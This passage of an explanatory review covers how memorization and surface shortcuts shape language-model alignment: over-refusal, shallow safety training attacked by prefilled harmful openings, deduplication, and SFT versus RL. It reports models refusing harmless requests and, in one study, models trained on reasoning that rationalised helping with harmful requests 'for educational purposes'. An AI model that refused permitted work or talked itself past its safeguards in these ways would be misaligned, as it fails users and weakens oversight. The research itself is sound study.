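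More recent measurements show how much depends on the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused only 2% of the harmless requests in XSTest before they trained it further. After four passes over one version of their data, which contained only refusals of political requests, it refused 74%. The same training cut unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. Because the model also refused most of the harmless requests, much of that drop could come from indiscriminate refusal rather than from a value carrying over from politics to other topics.

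### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

If the model has learned a cue, the natural remedy is to add exceptions to it. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. They compared these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Both sets accompanied the same refusals in training. For the Llama 3 model, the results were:

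| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Koala dialogue | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Grade-school math | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful requests not refused* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
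| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of math problems but let a few more harmful requests through. Refusals in this table are still higher than before training on all five harmless tests, so the paper overstates the result when it reports that they fell below that level. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the model still refused more than half of the requests. The paper defines its summary scores as the mean of the average refusal rate and the average rate of missed harmful requests, but for these experiments it adds the two together. In a second set of experiments, the scores match neither the sum nor the mean. Recalculating the scores from the individual results still puts the matched examples ahead of Alpaca every time.

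A set of 248 examples can work better than 22,000 because the amount of harmless data matters less than whether it keeps the model from relying on surface features to decide what to refuse. Alpaca instructions differ from the harmful requests in topic, length and style as well as in harm, so a model can fit both sets by refusing anything that doesn't look like an Alpaca instruction, possibly including a math problem. This rule no longer works when the harmless requests share their wording with the harmful ones.

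The harmless examples reduced refusals only when the match was close. When Xue and colleagues built them from the loosest paraphrases instead, the model refused 60.3% of the Koala requests, slightly more than with Alpaca. The refusals spread widely, but paraphrased harmless examples did little to correct them. If the 248 examples had taught the model to judge harm, such a small change in their content should have mattered less.

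López-Ávila and colleagues tested the same idea with pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in purpose, such as a request for propaganda about an election and a request for facts about it. Adding about 5,000 harmless requests of this kind to the refusal data reduced refusals of harmless requests in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The new pairs came from a separate collection of prompts, but the researchers had not finished checking it for near-duplicates of the training data. They also applied a KL penalty toward the original model on the harmless examples, so the gain comes from the new examples and the penalty together.

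Adding look-alike examples does not always work. When Lu and colleagues added harmless requests from XSTest to ordinary fine-tuning, compliance on XSTest rose from 73% to 75% in one model, from 66% to 74% in another, and from 79% to 84% in the third. The test overlapped with the training data, so a model that had memorized the added examples should have done far better. These models were closer to the previous section's model that relies on wording and gets the exceptions wrong than to the one that memorizes the exceptions, so making memorization harder would not have helped.

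Lu and colleagues used the same kind of data more effectively by training the models, before safety training, to give harmful requests and harmless but alarming ones different hidden states. They applied a contrastive loss to a middle layer and froze the later layers. The loss pulled together the hidden states of requests of the same kind and pushed apart those of different kinds, most strongly for the pairs that were hardest to separate. Afterwards, K between the two kinds of request was much lower, and ordinary safety training caused less over-refusal. The table gives compliance on OR-Bench, whose requests were not in the training data, and the share of safe responses to harmful requests.

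| Model | OR-Bench, ordinary | OR-Bench, look-alikes added | OR-Bench, contrastive stage | Safe responses, ordinary | Safe responses, contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The contrastive stage improved compliance on a new test with little loss of safety, though Llama 3 8B lost three to six points on several tests of general knowledge. The stage changed which requests the model treats as similar but put no limit on memorization.

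Zhang, Xu and colleagues paired their harmless requests with more informative responses. Each response answers a safe reading of the request and explains the concern about an unsafe one. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 of these pairs. On the *FalseReject* test, the share of responses that were at least partly helpful rose from 57.4% to 98.8%. On OR-Bench, which comes from a different source, it rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. The smaller gain on OR-Bench suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to requests like those in training, or to a response format that scores well on them.

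### The repeated refusal sentence

Repetition clearly matters in one place, the sentence that opens a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest was:

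| Response to harmful training requests | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Stock statement and rationale | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 44% |
| Stock statement alone | 48% |
| One of 15 varied statements and rationale | 55% |
| Rationale alone | 71% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% |

On two sets of harmful requests, compliance was between 2% and 6% in every condition, so the models had not simply become more permissive. Varying the statement helped, as the memorization hypothesis would predict, but removing it helped about twice as much. A fixed polite phrase with no reference to danger did almost as much damage as a fixed refusal, probably because any fixed opening lets the model recognize a type of request and start a stock response before it has to write anything about the particular request. A rationale can't begin the same way every time, so the model needs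 information about the request to write even the first few words of its response.

Kim and Kim then tested whether the statement ties refusal to particular words, using "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Each version of the data targeted one word, and only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing that word opened with the stock statement. They tested the models on 50 harmless requests for each word. When the statement opened responses to "shoot" requests, compliance with harmless "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72%. For "kill", it fell only from 82% to 76%, or three requests. Compliance fell most for "money", from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was used with any of the other words instead. The models had learned to link refusal to the chosen word, and had also become more reluctant to comply in general.

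This is not memorization, because the stock statement isn't specific to any one training example. Kim and Kim also tested a base model without fine-tuning, by putting two safety examples in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 52% of the harmless XSTest requests when those examples contained a stock statement and a rationale, and with 81% when they contained only rationales. Prompting changes no parameters, so the difference cannot come from safety examples that the model memorized in training.

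### Safety training that changes mostly the opening

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's responses. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests in a standard test with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of these requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". Because the base model could already continue a refusal, safety training only had to teach it to start one.

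To find out where training had changed the model, they compared the aligned and base models at each position in a set of harmful responses. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a request x and a response y, the divergence at position k is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

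where π is a model's probability for the next token, y with the subscript <k is the response up to that position, and v runs over all possible next tokens. If the two models make the same prediction, the divergence is zero. If there are only two possible tokens and training raises the probability of one from 10% to 90%, it is about 1.76. In both the Llama and the Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

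The training loss does little to prevent this. The probability of a complete harmful response is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Making the first token very unlikely therefore makes the whole response very unlikely, even if the probability of the rest given that token doesn't change.

This is also a shortcut. Memorization does not explain it, because thousands of refusals share the same few openings and a model can reuse them on requests it has never seen.

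In the first of two remedies, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the target was an ordinary refusal, and half the time it was a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Also training on ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, helped preserve its usefulness. After this training, the divergence was much higher at later positions. The rate of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 4.5% on one adversarial test and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The refusals that come after a harmful opening are exceptions to the shortcut, since such an opening no longer means that a harmful continuation should follow.

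The second remedy is a form of regularization. It limits how far later fine-tuning can move the model's predictions, and it does so most strongly for the first five tokens. The loss at position t is

$$\frac{2}{\beta_t} \log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t}\right), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the model in training and β_t sets the strength of the constraint. At the start, the two models are identical and the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the new model comes to favor the training token more than the aligned model did, the gradient shrinks toward zero, and it shrinks faster when β_t is large. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the Llama model gave harmful responses to 23.4% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. With the constraint the figure was 3.2%, and the summaries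 were nearly as good. But this regularizer protects the shortcut instead of replacing it. A model that had learned only to start refusals would still have learned only that.

Later research has looked for the cause. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to next-token training in general, in which early tokens receive stronger gradients. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a more specific result. Suppose that, once a response is under way, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its next-token probabilities is then smaller than

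$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw scores. If ε is small, the later tokens of a refusal teach the model almost nothing, because it already predicts them. The logic resembles that of Bayat and colleagues' theorem: once the model fits the data, the loss stops correcting it. But the theorem assumes near certainty. When Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in two Llama base models, they rose after the first tokens to levels of around 0.5. At 0.5 the bound is simply C, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't predict its size.

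Models may represent harm well past the opening of a response, even when this does not change their behavior. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful responses partway through with the tokens that normally start an assistant's turn, and examined the model's hidden states at those tokens. Harm became easier to detect from those states as the response went on. This suggests that the model had a usable representation of harm, but that safety training had not connected it to the model's behavior at that point.

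Several newer training methods change more than the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely the aligned model was than the unaligned one to produce each token of an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, the average difference in log-probability was 9.0 with a staged curriculum, compared with 3.3 with the baseline method. In natural logarithms, that is a typical reduction by a factor of about 8,100 instead of 27. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a high KL divergence throughout responses to safety-related requests and a low one on general requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained two models on their structured responses and found larger changes beyond the first five tokens than in the developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

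However, a deeper change does not necessarily make a value generalize better. The divergence measures how much training changed the model's predictions at each position, not what in the request caused the change. A model that refused every request containing "kill", and kept refusing to the last token, would also have a high divergence at every position.

### Following surface features without training

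Over-refusal experiments usually change both the training data and the model's parameters, which makes it hard to separate memorization from the model's existing tendencies. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by putting the examples in the prompt. Each prompt described a user's choices between two AI systems, and the chosen system always combined the same value with the same surface feature. For example, a user might always pick a system that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. These choices are equally good evidence that the user cares about avoiding harm and that the user likes formal writing.

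The test question then swapped the features. The model had to predict whether the user would choose a system that avoids harm and writes informally or one that promotes justice and writes formally. If v₁ and s₁ are the value and surface feature that the user chose before, and v₂ and s₂ are the ones the user rejected, the deep value generalization rate over K questions is

$$\text{DVGR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{prediction}_i = (v_1, s_2)\big]$$

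The term in the sum is 1 if the model predicts that the user will stick with the value, and 0 if it predicts that the user will stick with the surface feature. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. The benchmark uses eleven values, such as fairness and caring, and 20 surface features that human raters judged to be relatively shallow and neutral.

Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the mean rate was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Larger models did slightly worse overall. Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which makes sense because every additional example fitted both explanations. The rate varied more between values, reaching 0.51 for tradition.

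The models never trained on these examples, so memorizing them cannot explain the result. Deduplication or weight decay during alignment training would have had no memorization of them to reduce. The models already preferred the surface feature, presumably because of earlier training, and a similar preference could influence what they learn from fine-tuning data with the same ambiguity. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test this, and the nine models date from 2024 and early 2025.

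It is also debatable whether 0.30 is a failure. The model is asked to predict what a particular user would choose, so its answer isn't a sign of its own values, and a user who has picked formal writing 40 times out of 40 may really like formal writing. People predicted the choice that matched the user's preferred value 91% of the time, but they had been told that value and didn't have to infer it from examples. The benchmark therefore shows which explanation models favor when the evidence supports both equally, but not that people would favor the other one.

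Tests with explicit instructions partly answer this objection. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to generalize the underlying value, the mean rate rose only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step without that instruction lowered it to 0.25, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models matched options to values with high accuracy when told which values the options represented, so they could recognize a named value, but they rarely inferred it from the choices alone.

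## Repeated data, deduplication and varied examples

In the Deep Value Benchmark, models made almost the same predictions after seeing 40 choices that fitted both explanations as after seeing five. Models should learn even less from exact copies of an example, because the first copy already contains everything in the others. But each copy gives the model another chance to memorize the example, so removing copies (deduplication) is the most direct way to reduce memorization. Deduplication has clear benefits in pretraining, but in fine-tuning, several experiments have found that models generalize better after many passes over a small dataset, even once they have memorized it.

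### What counts as a duplicate

Exact deduplication removes text that appears word for word more than once. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built a tool that finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that two documents share and deletes it from one of them. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the tool joins the whole dataset into one sequence and sorts its suffixes. A suffix is the text from any given position to the end. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts suffixes that begin the same way next to each other, so a single pass through the list finds every repeated passage.

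Near-duplicates differ in only a few words, like two flight advertisements that are identical except for the cities and dates. A second tool by Lee and colleagues treats each document as a set of five-token sequences. It compares two documents, A and B, by the share of these sequences that they have in common:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Computing s for every pair would also be slow, so the tool works from a compressed signature of each document, a technique called MinHash. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, the probability that it flags a pair as a possible match is

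$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

This is 0.04% when s is 0.5, 30% when s is 0.7 and 99.5% when s is 0.8, so the tool behaves almost like a cutoff. It treats a flagged pair as duplicates only if a slower token-by-token comparison confirms the match.

Semantic deduplication looks for documents that mean the same thing in different words. A separate model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the method discards documents whose embeddings nearly coincide. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) removed near-duplicates from web text about manufacturing and then applied semantic deduplication. The two steps together eliminated about 80% of the documents. The cutoff for similarity is hard to set. Many systems discard a document if its embedding has a cosine similarity above about 0.95 with another (1 means the two point in the same direction). *CuraWeb*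 (2026) replaced the fixed cutoff with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, to keep technical documents that a fixed cutoff would discard.

In an alignment dataset, exact deduplication would remove a second copy of a request about a bomb that fits in a backpack. Near-duplicate removal would probably also remove a version with "suitcase" in place of "backpack", and semantic deduplication could remove a complete rewording.

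### Repetition during pretraining

Lee and colleagues found duplicates in all four of the standard datasets they examined. Near-duplicates made up 3% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and almost 14% of those in a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared in C4 more than 61,000 times. When models trained on the original data wrote text without a prompt, over 1% of the tokens were in passages copied from the training data. Deduplication cut this by a factor of ten. Models trained on the deduplicated data predicted held-out text at least as well, with fewer training steps.

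*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites later evidence that models memorize a text more as the number of copies increases, and that this increase is steeper in larger models. The survey also notes that repeating a text gives it more weight in training, which can be useful if the text is especially valuable.

Repetition can also damage skills unrelated to the repeated text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on data in which 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. When the sample was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well on held-out text as a model less than half its size. Repeating a sample a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny sample a very large number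 of times. The researchers suspect that the worst case lies in between because the sample is then small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

The researchers tested copying by giving models the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book eleven times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated the number of times that did the most harm, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size, though their general predictions were no worse than those of a model 15% smaller. Induction heads also deteriorated. These are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will follow again. Induction heads work on any text, including text the model has never seen, so their deterioration is good evidence that memorization can crowd out a general ability. The effect on Python code,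 a different kind of data, was smaller. Predictions got slightly worse, mostly when repeats made up at least half of the training data.

The models forgot the repeated text during fine-tuning on other data but still performed worse than models pretrained on unique text, and even worse than models trained from scratch.

Hernandez and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, which was too little for the large ones by later standards. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with amounts of text scaled to model size. They again devoted 10% of the tokens to repeated documents and varied only how concentrated the repetition was. That 10% could be 1% of the corpus repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. At the worst setting, a model with 344 million parameters did no better on held-out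 text than one trained on unique data with two-thirds of the computation. For a model a tenth of that size, the worst setting wasted about a fifth of the computation.

The most damaging number of repetitions, R, fell almost in proportion to the number of parameters, N:

$$R_{\text{peak}} \approx 2.31 \times 10^{10}\, N^{-0.96}$$

The smallest model did worst when it saw about 50,000 tokens 1,400 times, and the largest when it saw 4.5 million tokens 155 times. A larger model can memorize more text from fewer repetitions, so repetition that is harmless in a small test model may be harmful in the full-sized one. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, which suggests that it is not specific to language models.

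Stronger models may also treat more documents as duplicates. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compared the parameter changes (gradients) that a document and its translation would cause. In weak models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language. In stronger models, the two gradients pointed in more similar directions, so the translation taught the model less that was new. A simplified theory in the paper makes this quantitative. Suppose that n documents express K different meanings equally often, and that ρ is the share of the training signal that depends on meaning instead of wording. The number of documents that effectively contribute is

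$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

With 10,000 documents and 1,000 meanings, the effective size of the dataset is about 5,000 documents when ρ is 0.1 but only 1,000 when ρ is 0.9. The higher ρ corresponds to the model that understands the dataset better.

Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test this directly, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in for documents with the same meaning. Drawing from a limited pool of documents hardly affected their small models, but the harm grew quickly with scale. They also measured how closely documents crowd together as a corpus grows. Crowding began to accelerate at a corpus size ten times smaller in a synthetic corpus than in ordinary web text. This could matter for alignment midtraining, where thousands of generated stories about a well-behaved AI may contain far fewer distinct lessons than their number suggests.

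Nearly all of these experiments measured how well models predicted ordinary text. A model that predicts text better has more general knowledge to draw on when it later learns a value, but none of these experiments tested this indirect benefit.

### Generalizing from facts learned by rote

Memorized material can also be a starting point for generalization. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) made up 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who someone's mother is. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 20 passes on strings like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token. They then trained it for one pass on 50 of the facts for each relation, phrased as ordinary questions ("Who is Gene Finley's mother?").

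After rote learning alone, the model gave the right answer to 36% of ordinary questions it had never seen. After the second phase, with a single phrasing in training, this rose to 76%. The model could also use facts that had appeared only in the rote phase, and it could answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For one relation, Wu and colleagues varied the amount of rote learning and kept the second phase the same:

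| Passes in the rote phase | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy on new phrasings | Probability of the right answer, new phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

The model's recall was perfect after six passes, but further repetition still helped. Even a single fact in the second phase brought accuracy on new phrasings to about 75% if the model saw that fact eight times.

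The meaningless token seems to matter because the model can later attach the meaning to it. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found that models did not generalize if they had memorized pairs of names with nothing between them. Models that had memorized the facts with an ordinary phrasing could learn a second phrasing, but then did much worse with the first.

However, the model had to memorize who Gene Finley's mother is because it could not work that out from any rule, and what it generalized was how to recall the fact when asked in new ways. A value has to produce the right behavior in cases whose answers the model never stored. The closer parallel is a model that memorizes a description of how it should behave and later learns to act on it. Rote learning might help there, but Wu and colleagues point out that a small amount of later training can attach a harmful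 meaning to memorized material as easily as a useful one, and that risk would apply too.

### Does SFT memorize where RL generalizes?

The best-known claim about memorization in fine-tuning comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed instructions through a city, giving its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules. Each task had a text-only version and a version with images.

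| Test with changed rules | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved performance under the new rules in every case, and SFT made it worse. But the model needed some SFT before RL, because otherwise it did not produce answers in a stable format.

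Chu and colleagues define memorization as reproducing training examples almost exactly, but their evidence for it is poor performance under new rules, which a shortcut would also cause. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that a shortcut caused much of the poor performance. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The actions in Sokoban were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompt gave them new names, such as A, B, C and D. After ordinary SFT, the models never succeeded with the new names.

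To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test in which the prompt gave the actions new names but only the old names were scored as correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. They fixed this by giving the four actions random names in every training example. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in Sokoban, including on puzzles harder than any in training.

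| Training | Original names | New names | Fake test | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 93% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 0% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 3% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 0% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 0% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

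The model in the first row solved 64% of puzzles on a grid larger than any it had seen, which it could not have done if it had only memorized its training puzzles. It had learned a general way to play and a shortcut for naming its moves.

Varying the names fixed only that shortcut. Success on harder puzzles fell slightly, and it improved only when the training examples also included written-out reasoning. The card game gave a similar result. Varying the value of the face cards in training raised a Llama model's success from 0% to 64% when they counted as 5, but only to 10% when they counted as 12, which was outside the range of ordinary card values in the training data. Training on reasoning instead raised success with face cards worth 12 to 83%, and combining reasoning with varied card values raised it to 90%. So variety seems to help mainly with the kind of change that the training data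 contains. For alignment data, this suggests that rewording chat requests may do little to prepare a model for work as an agent.

Lin and colleagues also tried two forms of regularization that keep the model close to its original state. With the new names, both did better than ordinary SFT but worse than varying the prompts. They could also slightly reduce performance on the original task and on harder puzzles.

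SFT's best results in these experiments depended on RL. The written-out reasoning came from another Qwen model that had already gone through RL on the same tasks, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. The experiments show that SFT can teach a model a general method once someone has good examples of it.

### Many passes over few examples

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that SFT worked better with many passes over a few examples than with many different examples. We would expect the opposite if memorization were the main obstacle to generalization. They trained models on long written-out solutions, using 51,200 updates in every run, and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They measured memorization by how often the model's top prediction matched the next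 token in its training examples.

| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B: training tokens predicted | Olmo3-7B: test accuracy | Qwen3-4B: training tokens predicted | Qwen3-4B: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

The larger model more than doubled its accuracy as it went from partial to complete memorization, and further passes made no difference. The smaller model was most accurate just before complete memorization and got much worse afterwards. Predictions on held-out solutions kept getting worse while test accuracy rose, so stopping training at the first sign of overfitting would have lost much of the benefit. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison, if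 anything, favored the single pass.

Part of the gain was fairly superficial, in that the model learned to finish more of its answers before running out of space. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of them after a single pass and about 89% after 32 passes. Solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well for training as correct ones, so the models were probably learning how to carry out and finish a long piece of reasoning more than anything about the particular problems. Kopiczko and colleagues leave open the question of why repetition helps.

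Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, obtained similar results on tasks further from the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on mathematics and found that repetition and variety both helped. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over about 2,500 examples led to 51.7% accuracy on programming problems and 59.9% on science questions, compared with 45.4% and 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 examples. Eight passes over all 20,000, with the same number of updates but larger batches, did better still, at 55.1% and 63.3%.

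Performance outside mathematics often fell early in training, then recovered to above its starting point. Ren and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies stopped during this dip, which would make SFT appear not to generalize. The recovery depended on the model. With identical data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved in every area, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse and seemed to imitate only the length of the solutions. Overtraining eventually caused broad losses, but mainly when the researchers combined 16 passes through the data with a high learning rate that never decreased.

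The same training made the models less safe. They complied with harmful requests much more often after SFT on long reasoning than after SFT on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning. They also more often justified helping, for example by deciding that a request was "for educational purposes". Signs of this appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles and then treated their own refusal as an obstacle. If so, a habit learned from mathematics generalized very well to harmful requests, where it was undesirable.

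### How much of the gap is in the data?

SFT and RL usually differ in both how much data they use and how they use it. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model attempted each mathematics problem eight times during RL, while SFT in the usual comparison used one correct solution per problem. RL on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on roughly 15,000 solutions matched RL in mathematics but scored lower than RL on the other tests.

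Hou and colleagues then gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, and its performance on the other tests came close to RL's. When they added incorrect attempts, for a total of about 138,000 examples, SFT matched RL. SFT outperformed RL when 90% of the examples came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

To explain why more solutions helped, the researchers used another language model to label the methods in each solution. A few methods were very common and most were rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often and more successfully on the other tests. This resembles Feldman's argument about rare cases, except that here the rare examples taught methods that were useful on different kinds of problems. A developer who treated many solutions to the same problem as semantic duplicates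 and removed them might discard these rare examples.

The result is weaker evidence for SFT than it appears, because most of the best data came from a model that RL had already improved, as in the Sokoban experiments. Output format may also explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below what guessing should achieve, most likely because the model often failed to give its answer in a format that the scoring software could parse.

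Less is known about whether RL has an advantage in teaching values. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared RL with SFT for safety training of reasoning models and found that RL generalized more broadly and needed less data. The benefits of SFT varied by model and were larger when the safety examples resembled text the model already predicted well. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that examples from a closely related model can work better than those from a stronger one.

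### Removing copies and adding variety

Deduplication and variety both reduce the share of the data that any one example takes up, but they affect shortcuts differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with 100 exceptions, if every request appears ten times, deduplication leaves the exceptions at 10% of the data, and a model that relies on wording still gets 90% of its training requests right. If only the 900 ordinary requests appear ten times, deduplication raises the exceptions from about 1% to 10%. That should help, for the same reason that discarding ordinary examples helped in Sagawa and colleagues' work. But if the developers had repeated the exceptions on purpose to give them more weight, deduplication would remove that weight.

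Deduplication cannot add exceptions that the data lacks. Every Sokoban prompt in the original training data used the same action names, so the model could still have taken the shortcut of ignoring the instructions after copies were removed. Exact deduplication could even have made things worse by deleting the repeated instructions from every prompt but one. Varied names worked because they changed the correct answer, so the model had to read the instructions to succeed. Rewording a request without changing the correct response does less to discourage this shortcut, and if Kazdan and colleagues are right, a capable model may treat the rewordings as copies anyway.

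Removing near-duplicates carries a particular risk for alignment data. Changing one word in the middle of a harmful 200-token prompt can make it harmless. The two versions share 191 of their 201 distinct five-token sequences, assuming none repeats within a prompt, so s is 0.95 and a filter that compares only the prompts would almost certainly discard one of them. But such pairs teach a model to attend to the harm instead of the surrounding words. To keep them, the filter would have to compare the responses as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, did this for its preference data, discarding a pair of responses only if the conversation, the preferred response and the rejected response were all identical to those of another entry.

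No published experiment appears to have deduplicated safety or preference data and then measured how a model trained on it behaves out of distribution. Developers treat deduplication as routine preparation, so they rarely train a comparison model on the data with duplicates left in.

There is more evidence on variety, though little of it isolates the effect. Anthropic has studied varied data in its work on teaching models the reasons for good behavior, and the matched harmless requests that reduced over-refusal were a form of variety aimed at one shortcut. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) mixed safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data to preserve a model's existing safe behavior, rather than to extend it to new situations. Adding more safety examples did not always make the model safer, and too many could make it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers looked for ways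 to choose the most useful ones. For guard models, which flag bad behavior by other models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more varied safety data reliably improved detection of some unfamiliar failures, such as scheming, but had little effect on detection of others or made it worse.

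## Weight decay and delayed generalization (grokking)

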